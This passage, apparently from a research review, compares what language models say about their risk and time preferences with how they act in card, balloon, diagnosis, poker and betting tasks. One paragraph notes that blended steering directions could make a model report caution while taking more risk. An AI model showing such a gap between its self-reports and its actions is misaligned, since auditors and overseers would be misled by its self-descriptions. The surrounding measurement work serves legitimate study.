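| Descriptions of a person | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6.6 (risk-taker), 8.9 (Big Five) | 0.7 (risk-taker), 0.4 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices | weak, inconsistent | 16 of 16 | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| Task instructions | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) | 6.2 |

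Descriptions of a person made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them reliably take more risks. The 40 cells come from five methods and four models, so they are not 40 independent tests, but none of the five methods reliably increased risk-taking in any model. Even at eight times the standard dose, the average effect on the tasks stayed within the range of random directions. At higher doses, some of these directions made Qwen more cautious with cards.

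A weak method of steering does not explain the gap between questionnaires and tasks. When the models received the same texts as ordinary prompts, the effects were typically about 11 times larger, but descriptions of a person still shifted questionnaire answers nearly six times as much as task choices, measured in log odds. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result for the self-regulated persona.

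Directions built from the model's own choices had a large effect on behaviour in the task they came from, but on the other risk task their effect was only 7% as large. For example, one direction built from card choices roughly doubled the odds of turning more than half the cards. On the balloon task, it raised the odds of choosing more than half the maximum number of pumps by only about 13%.

It is doubtful that these directions capture willingness to take risks. A model chooses more cards on boards with fewer loss cards or better payoffs, so the contrast between "many" and "few" boards is also a contrast between good and bad boards. Adding the direction may make a board look safer to the model rather than make the model more willing to take risks. That would explain why the effect barely transfers to the balloon task, where the quality of a card board is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues had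 the same difficulty separating perceived danger from the decision to accept it.

**Task instructions** at first seemed to move both the questionnaires and the tasks. But one of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", and a direction built from that text could simply favour large numbers. To test this, the researchers built 12 further directions for surface features, including task wording, quantities and the format of the answer. They then removed from the steering direction v whatever it shared with these:

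v′ = v − Σ(v·q̂)q̂,

where the q̂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the 12 surface features. For example, if v is (3, 4) and the surface feature lies along the second number, v′ is (3, 0).

After this removal, the task instructions kept about 65% of their effect on the questionnaires but 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%). The remaining effect on behaviour was no longer distinguishable from a random direction's effect at any dose. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour, so those directions did not mainly reflect a preference for large numbers.

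The 32% figure may be too harsh a measure, because a player in this game takes more risk by turning more cards. Removing "choose a larger quantity" therefore also removes part of what the instruction was meant to produce. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. A version of the task in which the bolder choice is sometimes the smaller number would separate risk-taking from choosing larger quantities.

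The scoring is also coarse because it compares only the probability of turning more than 16 cards with the probability of turning 16 or fewer. With one loss card, going from 6 cards to 12 doubles the chance of hitting it, from 19% to 38%, but the scoring treats both answers as equally cautious. In the balloon task, the models rarely answered with a bare number, so the scores rest on only about 4% of the probability they assigned to possible replies.

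### Three explanations for the gap

The researchers consider three explanations for why the model's self-reports and behaviour differ. The model may compute the two from different internal representations. It may have one representation of risk but use it differently when rating a statement than when picking a number of cards. Or the difference may be an artefact of asking in two different ways, so that the model is never in a comparable state.

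Steering weakens the third explanation but does not rule it out. The gap remained when both outcomes received the same internal change, but the prompts still differ, and the same change could have different effects from different starting points.

If one shared representation produced both the questionnaire answers and the risk-taking behaviour, some direction should move both. The only candidates were the directions from task instructions, and they no longer moved both once the surface cues were removed. The researchers therefore favour separate representations. As further support, they removed everything the directions that move behaviour shared with those that move questionnaire answers, and 92% to 97% of the effect on behaviour remained.

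Blending a behaviour direction with a questionnaire direction moved questionnaire answers and risk-taking the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the questionnaire direction in the blend moved them in opposite ways in 77% of cases. Someone with access to a model's weights could therefore make it report more caution while taking more risk in the card task.

Two directions can be almost unrelated and still produce the same behaviour, so separate directions do not prove separate attitudes. The directions from task instructions and from the model's own choices both move behaviour, yet removing either from the other left 92% of the effect. The paper also cites a search that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that all made a model write code. None of the five description methods moved behaviour, which is stronger evidence of separate attitudes than the geometry, but it concerns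 only those methods. A shared attitude to risk could exist along an untested direction, or in a form that adding a fixed list of numbers cannot affect.

The tests also covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This kind of experiment is possible on them because their weights are public, while the companies behind the most capable models do not give outsiders access to activations. The models answered in a single step without reasoning. A newer model that reasons first may calculate the best number of cards, as several did with the stated odds in Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, and then neither its self-description nor a mild push to its activations would change its choice much.

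Some larger models may also have a closer link between what they say and what they do. Only two of the 11 models in the study of intentions, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions when the researchers combined all four tasks. Researchers could repeat the steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B because its weights are open.

### Models trained to take risks

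*Tell Me About Yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to behave in a certain way, such as making risky economic choices, could describe that behaviour. The training included no self-descriptions.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to choose options such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, and had it rate how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100 and describe the behaviour it had been trained to show. They classified every answer in the test set as an accurate description of the training.

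The change behind this was very small. Training normally adjusts a layer's full table of weights, W. Bozoukov and colleagues left W fixed and trained only an addition to a single layer, which turned its output from Wx into

Wx + cB(Ax),

where x is the layer's input and c is a constant. In the smallest version, A reduces the input to one number and B is one fixed list of numbers. All that training could do was decide which direction to add and how much of it to add for each input, which is close to steering. Accordingly, when the researchers replaced the trained addition with a fixed steering direction, the model still described itself as risk-seeking every time.

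Bozoukov and colleagues built one such direction by searching for whatever made the risky answers in the training data most likely. It should therefore change choices as well as self-descriptions, which none of the directions in the four smaller models did once the surface cues were gone. But they scored only the self-descriptions, so they did not confirm that the choices changed.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the steering study, the directions came from boards that differed in how favourable they were. In the training study, the model learned to take the risky option in general, which is closer to a change in attitude. The questions also differed. "Risk or safety?" nearly restates the trained behaviour, unlike the items in DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on lotteries, its answers about financial risk changed more than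 those about other kinds of risk, which also suggests that the link between task behaviour and questionnaire answers is narrow.

Not every altered model gives risk-seeking answers to the questions. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, directions from training on insecure code produced such answers only 10% to 11% of the time. These directions were nearly perpendicular to the ones for risk, and Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models may be adopting separate personas for separate subjects.

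Training can also improve self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Ordinary questionnaires involve no such training, so their failure to predict card choices does not mean that models cannot learn to predict their own choices.

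An auditor therefore can't tell from a change in a model's self-description alone whether its decisions have changed. If the model starts to call itself risk-seeking after further training, the training may have changed its decisions, so there is good reason to test them. If it calls itself cautious because a prompt assigned it a cautious personality, its decisions may not have changed. The missing experiment is to train a model on risky lotteries and then measure its self-description, its lottery choices and its play in the card and balloon tasks, each in a separate session.

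## Stated trade-offs compared with the trade-offs implied by decisions

When a model's questionnaire answers fail to predict how it plays a card game, the two may measure different things. Medical diagnosis allows a closer comparison, because both the model's stated trade-off and the one implied by its decisions can be expressed as the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed illness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for this number and also worked it out from their diagnoses.

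The four models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each read short descriptions of patients and judged whether they had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic. The heart and diabetes cases were based on hospital and survey records, and the fever and colic cases were based on statistical models of childhood illness that a clinician specified.

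For each patient, the model gave a probability that the condition was present. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as deferring the diagnosis. They also asked how bad a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral should be considered relative to one another, once for the condition in general and again for particular patients.

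### From decisions to a cost ratio

Suppose first that the model cannot defer. It believes that the patient is ill with probability p, a false alarm costs c_FP, and a missed illness costs c_FN. Diagnosing the illness is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. Ruling the illness out has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Diagnosing is better when

(1 − p)·c_FP < p·c_FN, which means p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

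If a missed illness is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose the illness when its probability exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.33. Conversely, a model that starts diagnosing at a probability of t behaves as if a missed illness were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 0.2 implies a ratio of 4.

Deferral adds a third penalty. With penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, the best policy is to rule the illness out when its probability is below 0.05, diagnose it when its probability is above 0.5, and defer in between. Deferring is never the best choice if its penalty is more than about 0.91.

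Real decisions don't switch cleanly at a threshold, so Yamin and colleagues used the same softmax rule that turns a model's token scores into probabilities. Each action's score is its negative expected cost, and the temperature is 1. For a patient with p = 0.2 and costs of 2, 10 and 1, the expected costs are 1.6 for diagnosing, 2 for ruling out and 1 for deferring, which gives probabilities of 29%, 19% and 52%. They then fitted the three costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable. Doubling all three would make the predicted choices more decisive without moving the thresholds, so only the ratios between the costs describe the trade-off.

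### How often each set of weights matches the decisions

To compare the stated weights with the fitted ones, the researchers used the model's stated probability for each patient to calculate which action had the lowest expected loss. The table shows how often the model took that action.

| Model | Stated weights, general | Stated weights, per patient | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
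| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its own stated weights in less than a third of its decisions, the rate expected from picking one of the three actions at random. Models usually rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

The averages don't show the large differences between conditions. Each cell below gives the match for the general stated weights, then for the fitted weights.

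| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 43%, 83% | 33%, 77% | 22%, 70% | 0%, 99% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82%, 84% | 64%, 61% | 46%, 73% | 40%, 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47%, 50% | 66%, 60% | 64%, 60% | 42%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64%, 76% | 33%, 63% | 35%, 61% | 34%, 93% |

Diabetes accounts for much of the gap. Across the four models, the fitted weights match more decisions than the general stated weights do, by 58 percentage points on diabetes and by 18 points on average elsewhere. For Llama, however, the per-patient weights match more decisions outside diabetes than the fitted weights do (67% compared with 57%).

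A match of 0% alongside one of 99% suggests that the model made the same decision almost every time. Yamin and colleagues report that some models deferred on nearly every patient in some settings. If such a model assigns a high penalty to deferral in its stated weights, its decisions will never match them. Its decisions also contain little information about how it weighs missed illness against false alarms, because it rarely risks either. Fitting only the answers to "if you had to make a decision" would give a better estimate of the relative weight it gives these two errors.

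Another problem is that the question about costs was about what they should be in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not which costs the model itself applies. A doctor could sincerely say that a missed illness should count 10 times as much as a false alarm and still diagnose more cautiously than that implies. The model's stated costs may therefore differ from those implied by its decisions because they describe an ideal, not because the model misdescribes its own practice.

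### Scoring the weights on new decisions

Yamin and colleagues fit the weights and score them on the same cases, and describe no split between the two. The range of 61% to 82% therefore shows how well three numbers summarise the decisions they were fitted to. This gives the fitted weights an advantage over the stated weights, which were not fitted to those decisions.

The fitted weights are so few that their advantage is probably small if the study sampled 200 patients for each setting, as the team's earlier work on the same settings did. In four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, at least one set of stated weights matched more decisions than the fitted weights did. This is possible because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of exact matches.

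The more important problem is that the fitted weights aren't compared with a baseline. If a model defers on 95% of patients, always predicting "defer" matches 95% of its decisions without measuring any trade-off. The weights would need to predict its decisions on new patients better than that to show that they describe how the model weighs errors.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a weight for each attribute on 400 problems and tested the weights on 100 others. Across four model families, each with and without reasoning, the weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so fitted trade-offs can generalize to new decisions.

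Models named the attribute with the largest fitted influence in 61.0% of cases. Many disagreements were near-ties. In a related comparison, the disagreement rate was 42% where the top two attributes had similar influence and 11% where one clearly dominated. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted influence changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named attribute.

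### Whether the stated probability guides the decision

Fitting a cost ratio to a model's diagnoses requires its belief about how likely each patient is to be ill, and the stated probability is used as a measure of that belief. Suppose the stated probability is 0.2 whenever the model acts as if it were 0.1. If the model starts diagnosing illness at a stated 0.2, the fitted ratio will be 4, although the model treats a missed illness as 9 times as bad as a false diagnosis.

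Yamin and colleagues checked part of this by adding random noise to the stated probabilities. Shifting them by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, so small random errors are not a serious concern. However, this test cannot detect a consistent bias in one direction.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested the assumption more directly on the same models and conditions. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the decision should add none. But in all 16 combinations, the model's decisions still helped to separate sick from healthy patients who had been given the same probability. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models.

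The paper also tested whether decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The other six were consistent with a weak shift or none. Fitted weights are therefore less trustworthy for Llama, the model whose stated and fitted weights matched its decisions about equally well.

Evidence on newer models is more favourable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict all the answers. For the most capable models, predictions from this number ranked the answers to unseen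 questions correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. A single probability stated by the model had over 90% of that predictive power in the best models, and much less in weak ones.

Thirteen of the 16 questions asked for decisions, and 12 of these expressed the same trade-offs in different formats. A model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet on the disease wins 4 points or loses 1. All three formats imply a threshold of 20% for a risk-neutral chooser. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed threshold in every format. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B had different thresholds in different formats, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this reluctance to bet. The trade-off implied by a weak model's decisions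 may therefore depend on the format even if its belief stays the same.

A model asked for a probability and a decision in separate sessions may base the decision on a somewhat different belief from the one it stated. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, the particular line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. Asking for the probability and the decision in one session would avoid this problem, but the first answer could prime the second.

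### Adding a probability to the prompt

Yamin and colleagues also repeated the diagnostic question with a probability added to the patient's description. In one version, this was the model's own estimate from another session, so it contained no new medical information. The models still became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a false alarm. The share of decisions that the refitted weights matched rose too:

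| Model | No probability in prompt | Model's own estimate in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 95% |

This is a format effect, like the differences between choices and prices. The trade-off is the same, but the measured weights depend on how much of the calculation is already done in the prompt. The wording of the decision prompt may also contribute, because "Can you make a decision?" is partly a question about whether the information is sufficient, and a stated probability makes it easier to answer yes. The higher fitted cost of deferral need not reflect a stronger preference against deferring.

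The same shift appeared when the model was given the correct probability. The actual improvement in its decisions had a correlation of −0.26 with the improvement predicted from its original weights. Those weights should have predicted the improvement if the correct probability had only corrected the model's belief. With weights refitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, though some of that rise is automatic because the refitted weights were predicting the results of the same decisions they came from.

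Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted cost ratios towards the requested ones, but moved them away in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. A user who specifies that a missed illness is 10 times as bad as a false alarm therefore cannot assume that the model's decisions will reflect that ratio.

### General principles and concrete risks

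*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) covers a wider range of preferences but measures them more coarsely. Its risk section has 39 concrete cases and six general questions, which ask a model to endorse a principle such as risk neutrality or risk aversion. The study uses 11 wordings of each general question to estimate how often the model endorses each principle, and compares that rate with the share of concrete choices that fit the same principle.

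The researchers built the cases by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. One case offers $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. A variant adds that most players have recently chosen the gamble. In another case, a doctor must choose between saving 100 of 300 patients for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. Its variant describes the first option as 200 deaths.

If a model endorses risk aversion in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and chooses cautiously in 5 of 10 cases (50%), the deviation is the difference between the two shares, 0.32. The average deviation over the six risk questions was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, where 1.00 is a complete reversal. Without the question that had a deviation of 1.00, its average would be 0.36.

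Some of this is sampling error, because each general question has only six or seven concrete cases on average. A model that favoured one principle 70% of the time in both formats would still show an average deviation of about 0.18 if its answers varied independently. Gemini's 0.26 is not far above that.

The paper also reports a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.12. Both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers, and neither uses data from inside the model, though the paper interprets the difference as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. The divergence becomes very large when a model that always endorsed one principle chooses against it, and the question with the complete reversal contributes 60% of GPT-4.1's total.

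A model can change its answer without being inconsistent. Someone who describes themselves as risk-averse can reasonably accept a gamble when the odds are good enough. The variants that mention other players or reword the outcomes are stricter tests of consistency because they don't change the payoffs or odds. Averaging them with variants that change the odds or stakes mixes inconsistency with sensible adjustment. Wang and colleagues object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that none of these decisions has consequences for the model.

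The two example gambles are also flawed as tests of risk neutrality. Each offers two options with the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model is indifferent, but the prompt requires it to answer A or B. The researchers will then record a preference that the model does not have.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to the general questions 84% of the time on average across most categories, even though the prompts did not offer a neutral option. *Alignment Revisited* therefore leaves it out of the comparison. Claude did choose in the concrete cases, so forced choice gave usable data on its decisions but almost none on its stated principles.

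### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the lack of a neutral option affects agreement between stated and in-context preferences. They studied values in general rather than risk or time. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways. For the stated ranking, each model chose which value in every pair should take priority. For the in-context ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values that supported the chosen action.

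The researchers ran each test with a forced choice and again with two extra answers, "equal" and "depends". They excluded these neutral answers from the rankings and calculated the rank correlation between the two versions.

| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
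| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The apparent gap between Llama's stated priorities and its choices thus depended largely on whether the model could decline to rank two values. Mahajan and colleagues argue that forced questions turn weak or missing preferences into definite answers, and that removing those answers leaves the comparisons on which the model has a real priority. The rise to 0.7 fits this explanation, but the higher figure covers only the pairs that the model ranked when it could decline, not all the trade-offs it might face.

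The bottom row is poor evidence that stated and in-context values conflict. Each model was asked 1,200 stated questions, covering every ordered pair of the 16 values in five wordings. Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. A model at the inclusion cutoff of 99% neutral would have only about 12 other answers from which to rank the 16 values, and a ranking based on so few answers will correlate poorly with anything. Some models were also neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas.

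Two other results suggest that neutral answers reflect more than evasion, at least in stated preferences. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had stated preferences that matched their choices more closely when neutral answers were allowed only in the stated test (a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and agreement). There was no significant relationship when both tests forced a choice. Giving models their own stated ranking as an instruction also did not reliably make their choices match it, and it consistently reduced agreement for the Claude models.

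### Indifference in risk and time measurements

Most measurements of risk and time preference are designed to find the point of indifference, where a neutral answer would be correct. Suppose a model regards $19 today as equal to anything from $24 to $30 in 53 days, and picks the first option listed whenever it has no preference. If the $19 is listed first, the model takes it until the later amount passes $30, which gives a discount rate k of 0.011 per day. If the later payment is listed first, the model waits for any amount from $24 upwards, and k is 0.005. The order of the options therefore changes the estimated discount rate by more than a factor of two, even though the model's imprecise preference stays the same.

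Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaves like this on some questions, always answering "A" whichever outcome has that label. They argue that models have learned to express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers described the model's choices better. In the example, averaging would put the switching point near $27 and k near 0.008. This is a fair midpoint, but reporting it alone would hide that any k between 0.005 and 0.011 fits equally well.

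However, a model that always chooses the same letter isn't always indifferent between the options. In the investment prompts of Rios-Sialer and colleagues, one small Qwen model nearly always chose the first option, even when only one of the two could pay out before the deadline. Averaging its answers would make this failure to use the deadline look like a balanced preference. Because indifference and this failure can produce the same answers, researchers need questions with a clearly better option to tell them apart.

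Forced choice may also affect the exchange rates between lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from different countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as it did in Mazeika and colleagues' tests. When the scale included a neutral option, it consistently valued the lives equally. The equal answers could reflect real indifference, or training to avoid ranking lives. They do not predict how the model would allocate a scarce treatment, where "equal" is not an available action. The forced answers are closer to that situation, but they may come from very weak preferences that a small change in wording would reverse.

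Models may pick a listed option even when "none of the above" is available and correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems that included "none of the above" as an option. No model chose it when a valid solution existed. When none existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%. These results may not carry over to questions about patience, which have no right answers.

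Studies of risk and time should also keep "equal" and "depends" as separate answers. "Equal" marks the point of indifference, while "depends" may mean that the prompt lacks a relevant detail, such as the chooser's savings or whether the later payment is certain, which the researcher should then add. A third option, letting a coin toss decide between the two payments, could test for indifference without inviting a refusal. For a chooser who maximises expected utility, the toss is worth the average of the two options, so it is never better than the preferred one and matches it only when the two are tied. If a model chooses the toss at every amount from $24 to $30, the researcher can report a range for k instead of a single value.

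## Models acting on their choices

Wang and colleagues argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's answers do not count as revealed preferences when they have no consequences, as when it diagnoses an invented patient. In *Alignment Revisited*, for example, a model decides which way to steer a hypothetical runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues instead require a model to carry out what it chooses. Experimental economists use a similar rule with people, who often receive one of the options they picked, so an insincere answer could leave them with an option they like less.

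### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues offered 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then started on that task. There were three kinds of pair:

- a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures (900 trials per model)
- two questions in the style of the website Quora (900 pairs)
- two pieces of professional work from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of occupational tasks (720 pairs).

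Models finished the jobs and answered the questions. On the professional work, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens without warning the model.

More capable models had more consistent preferences over the Quora questions. The share of three-question sets with circular choices, or cycles, fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). Preference strength, the average distance of the choice probabilities from 50%, rose with capability for both the questions (a correlation of 0.51) and the professional work (0.55).

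These two trends may be one. Suppose a model ranks three tasks in a fixed order and picks the higher-ranked task in each pair with probability p. The chance of a cycle is then

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

which is 25% at p = 0.5 and 9% at p = 0.9. A model whose choices become more decisive will produce fewer cycles even if its ranking stays the same.

Order effects also produce cycles. The tasks appeared in random order, so a model that always picked the first one would have a cycle rate of 25%. Llama 3.3 70B came close to always picking the first task on the professional work, favouring it by odds of 257 to 1. Without the seven models most affected by order, the correlation between capability and cycles on the professional work was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for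 predicting behaviour, but it leaves open whether the more capable models have more consistent preferences or are just less affected by task order.

These experiments all measure preferences over tasks. They include no gambles or delays, so they can't be used to estimate a risk parameter or a discount rate. A model could rank every task consistently and still be inconsistent about risk, for example by choosing the safer of two bets but putting a higher price on the riskier one.

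### Whether the task is a stake

Whether a model has anything to gain or lose by doing the task is debatable, but its choice does determine what it produces for the rest of the session, and this seems to affect which option it picks. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter job more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. Among the nine models that always reason first, this gap was larger in more capable models (a correlation of 0.83).

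However, the model keeps nothing when the session ends, and it states its choice before doing any of the work. When it chooses, a model whose response will be cut off after 300 tokens is in the same position as one that will finish the work. For the model, an enacted choice therefore differs from a hypothetical one only in what the prompt leads it to expect. Wang and colleagues do not report a control that offers the same pairs and asks only for a choice, so it is unclear whether requiring the work changed any answers.

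Describing the stakes can change a model's choices, though. Mikaelson and colleagues had nine models choose between a sure number of tokens, a made-up currency, and an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They then told the models that the final number of tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores an AI received, how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how many dollars a person received. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a significant change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to the GPU cores or the steering, but accepted 0.67 fewer sure tokens in place of the gamble when a person would receive money. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the consequences.

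Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated these consequences as real. They also warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent that takes a series of actions towards a goal.

### Playing styles in poker

Poker lets researchers observe many decisions, each of which affects the chips available for the next. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and can fold, call (match the current bet) or raise. Two players must post bets called blinds, and betting starts before the first shared cards (the flop) are dealt.

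Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models at six-seat tables. Each player started with 1,000 chips, and the blinds were 5 and 10. The study used two measures:

- **Participation:** the share of hands in which the model voluntarily puts chips in before the flop.
- **Proactiveness:** the share of hands in which it raises before the flop.

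Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and 30 against the other five models. The participation figures below are each model's overall win rate divided by its wins per hand entered.

| Model | Participation against copies | Participation against other models | Hands won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 16% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 23% | 13% |
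| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 32% | 27% | 12% |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | 35% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 53% | 31% |

The models' order by hands played is nearly the same at both kinds of table, with only Claude and Qwen changing places. The middle of the order is uncertain because the paper's text gives a range of 18% to 23% for DeepSeek and Qwen against copies, which does not fit its own win rates. The ends are clearer, with GPT-5.4 playing the most hands at both kinds of table and Gemini the fewest. Against other models, GPT-5.4 entered and raised significantly more often than against copies, and Gemini did both significantly less often. Rong and colleagues found no significant change in either measure for the other four.

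The profiles are therefore fairly stable, but they may not reflect attitudes to risk. Entering more hands is correct play if the opponents fold too often. GPT-5.4 won the most hands at the mixed table, but a player can do that and still lose money. The paper reports the average size of wins but not of losses, so its figures are not enough to tell whether GPT-5.4 was playing well or gambling too much.

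Rong and colleagues also increased the big blind in steps from 10 to 200 chips, with starting stacks fixed at 1,000. Claude's participation fell by almost 5 percentage points per step, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. The paper describes these changes as adaptation to risk, but a player who cares only about expected chips should also play differently with a stack of five big blinds than with a stack of 100, because entering a hand requires betting more relative to what the player can win.

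### One fold, several explanations

A recorded hand from the mixed table shows how hard it is to infer a risk preference from play. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held a queen and a nine, and the shared cards were a queen, two jacks and a two. It folded rather than pay 280 chips to stay in for a pot of 680.

Suppose first that a call would have ended the betting. Claude would then have won 680 chips with probability p and lost 280 otherwise. The call breaks even in expected chips when 680p = 280(1 − p), or p = 280/960 ≈ 0.29.

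Claude had 900 chips left, so calling would have left it with 1,580 or 620. A player with utility u over its chips should call only if

p > [u(900) − u(620)] / [u(1,580) − u(620)].

With constant relative risk aversion, the threshold depends on γ as follows:

| γ | Chance of winning needed to call |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 29% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 51% |

The fold alone gives no estimate of γ, because Claude's belief about its chance of winning is unknown. If Claude put that chance at 35%, the fold implies a γ above about 0.5. If it put the chance at 20%, a risk-neutral player would have folded too.

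Misjudged odds can look like a preference. If the true chance was 35% and Claude estimated 20%, someone who worked out the odds from the cards would mistake Claude's low estimate for risk aversion.

Strategy also matters, because calling might have led to further bets. One more shared card was still to come, and Qwen had yet to act. A risk-neutral player with a 35% chance of winning could reasonably fold if staying in was likely to cost more than 280 chips.

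Skill affects both the estimate and the plan. A stronger player reads opponents better and knows which hands to continue with, so two players with the same γ can have very different participation rates.

Sports betting has the same problem. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave models historical data and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The goal was long-term growth, and the reward was the change in the logarithm of the model's money. That reward assigns a risk parameter of γ = 1, so the benchmark tests how well a model pursues a given risk attitude rather than which one it prefers. The best share of its money to stake is

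f = [rp − (1 − p)]/r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. With r = 1.2, a model that believes p = 0.50 should stake 8.3% of its money. If the true chance is 0.45, it should stake nothing. A model that overestimates its chances will therefore look reckless even if it follows the formula perfectly.

Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models failing to allow for errors in their estimates. Models also had to place at least one bet per matchday, even if only for a penny, at odds that included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%. Therefore, neither the losses nor the number of bets measures a model's appetite for risk.

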